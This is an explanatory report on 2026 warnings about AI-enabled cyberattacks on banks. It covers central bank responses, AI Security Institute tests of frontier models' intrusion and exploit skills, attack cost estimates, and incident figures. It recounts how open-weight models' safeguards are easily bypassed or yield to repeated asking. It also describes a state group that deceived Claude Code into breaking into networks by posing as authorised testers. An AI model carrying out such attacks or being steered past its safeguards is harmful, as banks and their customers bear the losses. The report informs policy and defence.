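# AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks: the Bank of England's October 2026 warning and the planned G7 exercise

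## What the Bank of England and the G7 said in October 2026

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attacker uses an artificial intelligence model for part of the work, such as searching software for flaws or writing code to exploit them. Banks are an obvious target because they hold money and personal data, and because most other businesses soon stop when payments do. During 2026, frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, became good enough at this work for central banks to treat such attacks as a danger to the whole financial system. In mid-October, the Bank of England and a meeting of finance ministers in Bangkok made announcements on the subject a day apart.

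On Thursday 15 October Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that banks could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks. Drawing on a Reuters dispatch, Colliander (2026) reported in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* that the Bank was already working with banks on far-reaching recovery plans. PYMNTS's *BoE Warns Banks Against AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) also reported the warning that lenders should not think themselves invulnerable. Breeden therefore wanted banks to plan for successful attacks and be ready to rebuild afterwards. The Reuters headline used the term "bare metal" recovery, which means rebuilding a compromised system from empty machines and trusted copies of software and data.

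The Bank published no speech by Breeden that month. Her remarks are known from press reports, and Colliander gives neither a venue nor a direct quotation. Her general point is clear, but the wording is a reporter's. The source for her reasoning is a speech she gave in June.

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) met in Bangkok alongside the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven attacks. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through decisions in an invented crisis without touching live systems. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October, and officials gave no date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). France, which held the G7 presidency,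 mentioned only discussions in the communiqué quoted by the Italian news agency Radiocor.

### Vulnerability, exploit, breach and patch

Suppose a bank's app lets customers download their statements, using software from a supplier that sells the same product to a hundred other banks. The app sends an account number to the bank's computer, which returns the statement. The programmers forgot to make the computer check that the account belongs to the customer who has logged in. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do something they should not be able to do.

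An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability. Here it might be a short program that logs in as an ordinary customer, tries account numbers one after another and saves every statement it receives. If a criminal uses it to get statements from the bank, the bank has suffered a breach, an attack that succeeds in getting into a firm's systems or data. The supplier fixes the vulnerability with a patch, a change to the software that adds the missing check.

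A software vulnerability can go unnoticed for years, and it does no harm until someone finds it and develops an exploit. Both steps used to take skilled people a lot of time, but AI models now do a growing share of the work. Releasing a patch also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to locate the flaw, then attack banks that have not yet installed the patch. The same exploit works against all of them because they run the same product.

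### Why Breeden expects some attacks to succeed

Breeden (2026) gave the speech *Agents of change* to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June. Her "most proximate" concern for financial stability was that agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves, was getting better at cyberattacks. She also covered AI in trading and payments.

Breeden began with the speed of AI progress. In 2019, the length of software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. By 2024 it was doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. Advances in spring 2026 suggested that the pace had picked up again. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, described a "step change" after testing Claude Mythos Preview, a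 model from the American company Anthropic. "We were surprised this Spring," Breeden said, and she told her audience to prepare for more surprises.

Banks can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, so the technology does not inherently favour attackers. Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, lists faster discovery of vulnerabilities and faster response to incidents among the gains for defenders. In June, Breeden described the immediate task as maintaining the defenders' advantage, which implies that she thought they still had one. She worried about whether they could keep it while hostile states and ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment) were already making the threat more severe.

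In May, the Bank and other British authorities had told firms to keep up with basic security maintenance, known as cyber hygiene. Breeden endorsed that advice but said it gave "only limited comfort". AI was finding many vulnerabilities, and each needs to be patched quickly. Banks have to install these patches, but so do their technology suppliers and the energy and telecoms companies they rely on, whose patching banks don't control.

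There may be little time to do it. Breeden quoted the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "the timeline is not years, it is months". She said that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the maker's control, may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed models, and that attackers can get round the open-weight models' safeguards. Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April, so a lag of that length would put similar skill within anyone's reach between August and December 2026. This range is rough, and Breeden said only "may", but the October warning falls within it.

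If patches arrive late somewhere, some attacks will get through. Breeden called stronger defences at each firm "essential, but not enough". Firms must also recover quickly from both attacks and faulty patches, such as the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world. She said the authorities should "place higher likelihood on simultaneous multi-firm disruption", improve how they test for it, and work out with the industry how to coordinate once it happens. She had several firms in mind because, as the statement app shows, an attacker can use the same method against a hundred banks if they are all missing the same check.

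In June she was still asking questions about recovery, including whether key firms should have to be able to rebuild core systems from bare metal. By October the Bank was working with banks on recovery plans. That work was the new part of the October remarks, which kept the same diagnosis of the problem.

In her June speech, Breeden cited tests of AI models, a forecast by security agencies and an accident, but no AI-driven attack on a bank. She also did not estimate how much more likely a serious one had become. Her argument is based on what the models can do, so it gives banks good reason to prepare but little help in deciding how much to spend.

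The Bank initially took a different position. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body that the Bank convenes, met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and declared the financial sector "prepared".

By contrast, Sam Woods, then the chief banking supervisor, told the Financial Times six weeks later, on 4 June, that if he had to name an unsettled area that could lead to a significant problem, weaknesses in banks' systems exposed by AI would be "top of the list", according to National Technology News' *AI-driven cyber threats top banking risks, says PRA chief*. At the end of August Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, warned the finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies to prepare for breaches that disrupt several firms at once, according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20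 over AI cyber risk to markets*. The agreement of three officials is weaker support than it sounds, because they all come from one institution. However, Sweden's central bank had judged in May that advanced models make attacks easier and faster to carry out, as Colliander recounts.

### Who can order banks to do what

A deputy governor's speech has no legal force. Whether banks must act depends on which authority takes the matter up, and by what means.

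The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, sets interest rates and supervises the main payment systems and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the whole UK financial system and publishes its view in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The FPC does not supervise individual banks. It can give regulators binding directions on some matters, such as bank capital and mortgage lending, but on cyber risk it mainly makes recommendations, and regulators must either follow these or explain why they have not.

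Those regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The PRA, which is part of the Bank and which Woods headed at the time of his June warning, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The FCA, a separate body, supervises conduct and markets. Both write binding rules for firms and can fine a firm, restrict its business or require an outside review of it. Their rules on operational resilience, a firm's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from disruption to its services, already apply to a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, can also bring a supplier on which many financial firms depend, such as a cloud company, under the regulators' direct oversight by designating it a critical third party.

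International bodies have much less power to compel banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20, but its recommendations bind banks only once a country writes them into its own rules. The G7 finance track, the regular meetings of the seven countries' finance ministers and central bank governors, also has no power over banks. Its members reach agreements and then use their own powers at home. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, drawn from the members' financial authorities, coordinates cybersecurity policy and exercises among them.

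By this measure, the main British guidance of 2026 was advice. In their joint statement of May 2026, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury wrote that firms "should consider" automated and AI-enabled defences and "should be able to" recover from disruption quickly. The statement created no new duty, but a bank would be unwise to ignore it, because supervisors can consider such advice when judging whether the bank meets the binding rules on resilience.

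The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro zone's largest banks, went further in July, using its existing powers to order banks to submit plans by 31 October for defending themselves against AI-enabled attacks. FStech reported the order in *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*.

Breeden's June speech hinted at change, and Seers (2026) saw a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. But when she said the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", she was referring to AI agents that trade or pay on a user's behalf. On cyberattacks, the new requirements she raised were about recovery, and she posed them as questions.

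### Timeline, April to November 2026

- April: Anthropic discloses that Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities; about 40 organisations get access, according to CMS's *AI and cyber risk UK regulators sound the alarm*.
- 14 April: Bailey says regulators must quickly understand what the model means for cyber risk, in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).
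- 22 April: The Bank's industry group calls UK finance "prepared".
- May: The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issue their joint advice to firms.
- 4 June: Woods puts AI-driven cyber risk at the top of his list.
- 17 June: G7 leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks of AI further, as Breeden notes.
- 30 June: Breeden speaks in Sintra.
- July: The European Central Bank orders banks to submit defence plans.
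- August: The Bank of Japan (2026) publishes a notice of the G7 Cyber Expert Group's cross-border exercise for 2026, which is separate from the October plan.
- 31 August: Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, reports Bailey's letter to the G20.
- 29 September: Sweden's financial regulator announces a review of firms' defences, with site visits, according to Colliander.
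- 15 October: Breeden says banks can no longer assume their defences will hold.
- 16 October: Katayama announces the G7 tabletop exercises.
- 21 October: The Bank is considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).
- 19 November: Financial watchdogs advise banks and insurers to make cyber risk a board-level responsibility, reports Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*.
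- November: The Bank confirms that its 2027 resilience stress test will include frontier AI threats, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

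## How AI models find and exploit software flaws

Much of the public evidence on how well AI models can attack computer networks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose phrase "step change" Breeden quoted. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Since April 2026 it has built a series of harder tests because new models solved the old ones.

### The stages of an attack

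An intrusion usually has four stages. The attacker finds a vulnerability, develops an exploit for it, moves from the first machine to others on the same network, and then carries out the attack's goal, such as copying customer records, locking up files for ransom or sending fraudulent payments. In the statement app, the first two stages were enough because the exploit gave the attacker the data directly. A bank's payment systems are deeper inside its network. An attacker who has broken into one outward-facing computer still has to find out what else is on the network, collect passwords and gain wider permissions before reaching the payment systems.

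Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, that AI agents suit this work because almost every step produces text a model can read, such as error messages, system logs or code. The agent finds out immediately whether a step worked and can adjust the next one. In their view, the turning point comes when a model can reliably link the steps and adapt them to a target with little human oversight.

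When searching for software flaws, an AI agent mainly saves time spent reading code. An attacker can run many copies of a model at once, each checking a different part of a large program. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, cites Palo Alto Networks, a security company that had early access to Mythos. The company said frontier models took under three weeks to do a year's worth of penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

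It is less clear that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and more searching finds more flaws with any model. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mostly saved people time checking which were real.

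Mythos made a much clearer advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test tasks, most of which measure this skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos worked from recently patched flaws and used 18 of 21 in the kernel, the core of an operating system, to crash the machine. It also built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. It built another eight working exploits from 18 security patches for the Firefox browser.

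Once inside a network, an agent can work for many hours without a break and keep track of everything it has found. The last stage of an attack often involves an unfamiliar system, such as the software that releases payments, and an agent can help there because it reads technical documentation far faster than a person. AISI uses simulated networks to test whether agents can combine these abilities.

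### The spring 2026 tests

One of AISI's two kinds of test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must find and exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI has about 95 of these tasks in four grades of difficulty, and the top grade corresponds to ten or more years of experience in cybersecurity. No model could complete a task in that grade before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on tasks in that grade, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

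Aldasoro and colleagues, who also draw on AISI's results, report scores of 68.6% for Mythos and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks later. The two published scores for Mythos differ by more than this 2.8-point gap, so it would be unwise to rank the two models on these tasks.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines linked by a chain of weaknesses. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

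A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, a range no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

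### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", its estimate of the length of capture-the-flag task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year.

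Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend substantially, but AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster one. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the tests could not measure the limit of its ability.

AISI had timings from human experts for just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The trend is still fairly robust. Leaving out any single model gives a pre-Mythos doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, close to the pace Breeden cited for general software tasks.

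A bigger problem is that AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task in these estimates, a fortieth of what an agent gets in a cyber range, to keep results comparable over the years. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the budget to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon for frontier models from roughly two hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend among models from the past year about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by the same proportion, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6). This is only an illustration, because AISI fitted the two trends to different sets of models.

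Newer models gain more from a large token budget because they can use it to keep working on long tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

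### The models of late 2026

The spring results are now out of date. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the best succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. AISI therefore consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, and built harder ranges.

The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

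The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware without planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had graded as easy (compared with 14% for Sol), 30% of the medium ones (15% for Sol) and 39% of the hard ones (17% for Sol). Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are poor judges of which challenges will be difficult for an AI model. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group, labelled "elite".

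Along the way Astra discovered several zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not know about. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Banks run databases of this general kind, and the makers cannot patch a flaw until they learn of it.

OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical", its highest risk category for cybersecurity and one it had given to no earlier model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a "Critical" model as one that can find unknown flaws and build working exploits in many well-protected systems without human guidance, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox (the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer). It also turned an ordinary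 user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

Irregular, by contrast, found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies set different tasks, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both findings may be right. OpenAI's rating deserves some weight because it led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening safeguards. Anthropic's models have also kept improving. The company reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests.

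### How far open-weight models lag

At first, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Restrictions like these give defenders a head start. How long it lasts depends on how soon someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities.

Breeden took her range of four to eight months from AISI's earlier work. In the summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI compared the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, with closed models. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on capture-the-flag tasks, and to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the cyber ranges.

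AISI warned that this estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would catch up with the spring's big jump. The first evidence came in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Kimi K3 fully completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had first done so in April.

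| Model | Weights | Full successes at The Last Ones | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By this measure the lag was about three months, but K3 was far less reliable, and the most capable American models were averaging 28.5 steps by then. The gap in exploit writing was wider. ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, tests how far a model can get towards running its own commands on the target. The leading models reached that point on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 on none. Closed models pulled further ahead in September, when Astra scored 100%. OpenAI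 suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it made a new set from 20 more recent flaws. On that set, Astra still ran its own commands far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Restricting access therefore delays the spread of the most dangerous skills, especially exploit writing, by some months. It cannot do much more, because once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, monitor how people use the model or ban users. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI did not need to undo it, because the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and complied when asked a few more times, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

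Closed models also answer some forbidden requests, though fewer than open models do. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further monitoring may catch some of the rest. Banks could reasonably use the months gained from restrictions to fix their systems, but it would be rash to assume attackers will never have such a model.

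### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack chain uses about 100 million tokens. They estimate that this costs $5,000–$10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on other frontier models, and as little as $50–$100 on cheap models such as DeepSeek. The costs are given as ranges because the tokens a model writes cost more than those it reads.

These are prices per attempt, and many attempts fail. If an attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying will spend an average of *C* ÷ *p* per success. The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times in ten, so the average cost per success is about $16,700–$33,300. The newer version finished it six times in ten, which lowers the average to about $8,300–$16,700.

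Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with any true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the cost per success could be as low as just under $8,000 or as high as about $150,000. The formula also assumes that each failure uses the whole budget and does not affect the next attempt's chances. At a real bank, a failed attack could alert the defenders, who might then block the route it used and make the next attempt harder.

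AISI's figures are much lower. It put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The BIS estimate implies $1,000–$2,000 for the slightly newer Opus 4.8. Discounts probably explain part of the difference, since an agent rereads much of the same text at every step and AI companies charge less for text their systems have just processed. If Mythos costs five times as much as Opus, as the BIS estimate implies, a Mythos run would cost around $425 based on AISI's figure for Opus. If three in ten runs succeed, each success would cost about $1,400.

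At an assumed $150 an hour, a human expert who took 20 hours to complete The Last Ones would cost $3,000. Mythos cost more than that at the BIS prices and less at AISI's. Either way, a criminal gang can start a hundred runs in an afternoon but would struggle to recruit a hundred experts. Neither estimate covers the cost of getting into the network, because AISI's agents start with that access.

The $50–$100 figure is the one most likely to mislead, because it is only the price of an attempt, and the cheap models of spring and early summer did not complete the chain in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind the frontier, and GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26%, but the rate is probably much lower for a model that usually stops a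 third of the way through.

In July, Kimi K3 completed an attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt cost $50–$100, a completed attack would cost about $500–$1,000, still well below the BIS estimate for a single attempt with Mythos.

### From a test network to a bank

In April AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI's test, The Last Ones, had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also started inside the network, where it had been given a path to the end. Large banks have security staff who watch for intruders around the clock, and their networks are far bigger than the test's 20 machines.

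To see how much these differences could matter, suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot retry a failed step. Its chance of completing 32 steps is 0.95³², or about 19%. If a larger network with more barriers requires 100 steps, the chance drops to 0.6%. Active defenders reduce it further. With a 2% risk of discovery at each step, the agent has a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps unnoticed.

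The same calculation shows why the caveats can go out of date so quickly. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% per step lifts the chance of completing 32 steps from 19% to 72%, and of completing 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%. Real agents can also retry failed steps, which improves their chances further. A modest improvement in a model can therefore turn constant failure into frequent success. This fits the results on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and the two Astra models always solved.

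Zero Energy also addresses two of the April objections, because it has stronger controls and no attack path planted by the testers. The result is evidence that the models can succeed without one. However, Zero Energy is still a simulation, and the count covers only completed runs. An attacker using Astra would also have to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off, or else use an open-weight model, which would be less capable.

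Some of Irregular's results are better news for banks. One of Astra's new exploits ran code inside a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need a second exploit to take over an ordinary user's computer. Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at evading security measures, with a success rate of 52% against 51%, even though its success rate on long, multi-stage attack scenarios had risen from 27% to 59%. A bank that can spot an intruder early and cut off its access still has a good chance of stopping an AI agent. The financial system as a whole is at greater risk, because someone who can attack a hundred banks cheaply needs only a few of them to fail to spot the intrusion.

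## What real attacks show so far

Attacks on companies rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and AI agents carried out some of them. Nobody has yet shown how much of the rise is due to AI. There is no public evidence that thieves used AI in the largest known thefts from financial firms that autumn, and officials quote statistics that measure different things over different periods.

### What the incident figures count

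Financial firms sent the FCA 38 reports of cyber incidents in October 2026, according to Seers (2026), in *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*. The only higher month was June 2023, with 49. The FCA regulates insurance brokers and price comparison websites as well as banks, so this is not a count of banks attacked. The total also counts minor and disastrous intrusions equally.

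October looks even more unusual compared with the annual totals. The FCA received 63 reports in 2025/26, about five a month and roughly a quarter of the level four years earlier (Simms, *FOI*, 2026). If both counts use the same definition, October had seven times that monthly average.

The long fall before October is a reason for caution. Serious attacks on the country as a whole were increasing for part of that time, so attackers were probably not losing interest in British finance. Some of the fall may come from changes in what firms chose or were required to report.

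The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts attacks on British organisations of every kind and rates the worst as "nationally significant". Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC recorded 89 such incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. In a 2026 Bank of England speech, a member of the Financial Policy Committee cited this increase as evidence that serious disruption was becoming more frequent.

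The number of nationally significant incidents then broke the trend, falling 61% to 80 in the year to August 2026, the year Mythos appeared (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC received slightly more reports than the year before (1,831, up from 1,727), but fewer incidents needed its help (337, down from 429). It rated about 24% of the incidents it helped with as nationally significant, down from 48%. Either the attacks became less severe or the agency became stricter about the label. In both cases, the figures do not support the idea that AI was already driving up the number of the most serious attacks by the summer. However, the count ends just before the months when the NCSC noticed attackers using AI much more.

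Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also gave a larger figure in a lecture at RUSI, the defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that he said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed that about three quarters had links to states. This count probably includes many incidents that were not nationally significant, so it does not contradict the figure of 80.

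In a May 2026 report by the American telecoms company Verizon, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, according to CMS. This was the first time in 19 years that exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials, meaning passwords and other login details. AI making flaws easier to exploit could explain the change, but so could firms getting better at protecting passwords, which would raise the share of breaches that begin in other ways. A bigger problem for the AI explanation is that most of the breaches must have happened before Anthropic disclosed Mythos, because Verizon published the report only weeks later.

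Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received reports of 1,371 cyber incidents involving personal data from July to September 2026, the most in any quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Most were categorised as "other", so the nature of the attacks is unclear. Reported ransomware attacks have fallen every year, from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026. Criminals may be switching from locking up data to stealing it and threatening to publish it. The security company Sophos counted more than 1,200 new victims on the gangs' websites in October, the most it has recorded in a month.

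The broadest evidence from outside Britain is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most saw large increases in October. Seven of them gave a comparison with a year earlier that shows how much their experience varied:

| Firm | Incidents in October 2026, compared with a year earlier |
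|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled |
| Kroll | Up 72% |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Flat |
| Huntress | Flat |

These firms sell protection against attacks, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, which makes the two flat results more believable. Other firms in the survey reported requests for help, which had tripled at Wiz and risen fivefold among GuidePoint's regular customers. Requests are a poor guide to the number of attacks when security firms are fully booked, because a victim turned away by one firm will call another, and several firms may count the same victim. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

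### Why the rise does not prove that AI caused it

If the FCA received an average of five independent reports a month, a month with 38 would almost never happen by chance. Something changed in October, but reports often share a cause. The FCA received its record 49 reports in June 2023, when criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from hundreds of organisations around the world. A single attack on a supplier can therefore produce a spike without AI. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, a rise of 60% in a year, so shared causes are becoming more common. The October figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 38 firms had a supplier in common.

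The number of reported incidents can also rise without any increase in attacks, for example if a regulator lowers the threshold at which firms must report. Warnings can have a similar effect, because a bank that has read the authorities' joint statement on AI will probably search its systems more carefully and find intrusions it would otherwise have missed. Business surveys avoid some of these problems, but their results are erratic. The share of British businesses reporting a breach has moved between 32% and 50% since 2017 with no steady upward trend, according to Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability*.

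Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, even when a breach has been studied closely. They reconstruct events from records of commands and network traffic, and an AI agent runs the same scanning and password-collecting programs as a human attacker. Speed is a clue, but ordinary scripts are fast too. If the attacker used a model only beforehand, to write an exploit or a convincing email, the victim's records may contain no sign of it.

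The best evidence is the attacker's exchange with the model. An AI company can read it if the attacker used the company's own service, but not if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine. As open models improve, AI companies will probably see a smaller share of what attackers do.

Victims' own impressions are much weaker evidence. Almost a quarter of British businesses told the insurer QBE that they believed they had had a cyber incident involving AI in some way. That description could cover anything from a well-written scam email to an agent that breaks into a network by itself.

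### Cases in which attackers used AI

The most detailed accounts from 2025 come from Anthropic, which could read the attackers' instructions to its models. That August, it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and government bodies. The agent helped break in, chose which data to take and drafted the extortion messages. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

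In November 2025 Anthropic described a more automated campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and broke into a small number of them. Human operators picked the targets and built a system that let Claude Code work through each attack. They deceived the model by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was doing authorised security testing. Claude then explored the networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

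Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per attack. The model invented some passwords and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's records gave it strong evidence of what its model did, but outsiders could test much less of the account, especially the attribution to China, because the company did not name the victims.

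By autumn 2026 attackers could download much of the software that the Chinese group had built for itself. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), posted on 24 November, described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, developed for authorised security testing, connect an AI model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack. The most prominent is Artex, and the NCSC named five others, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

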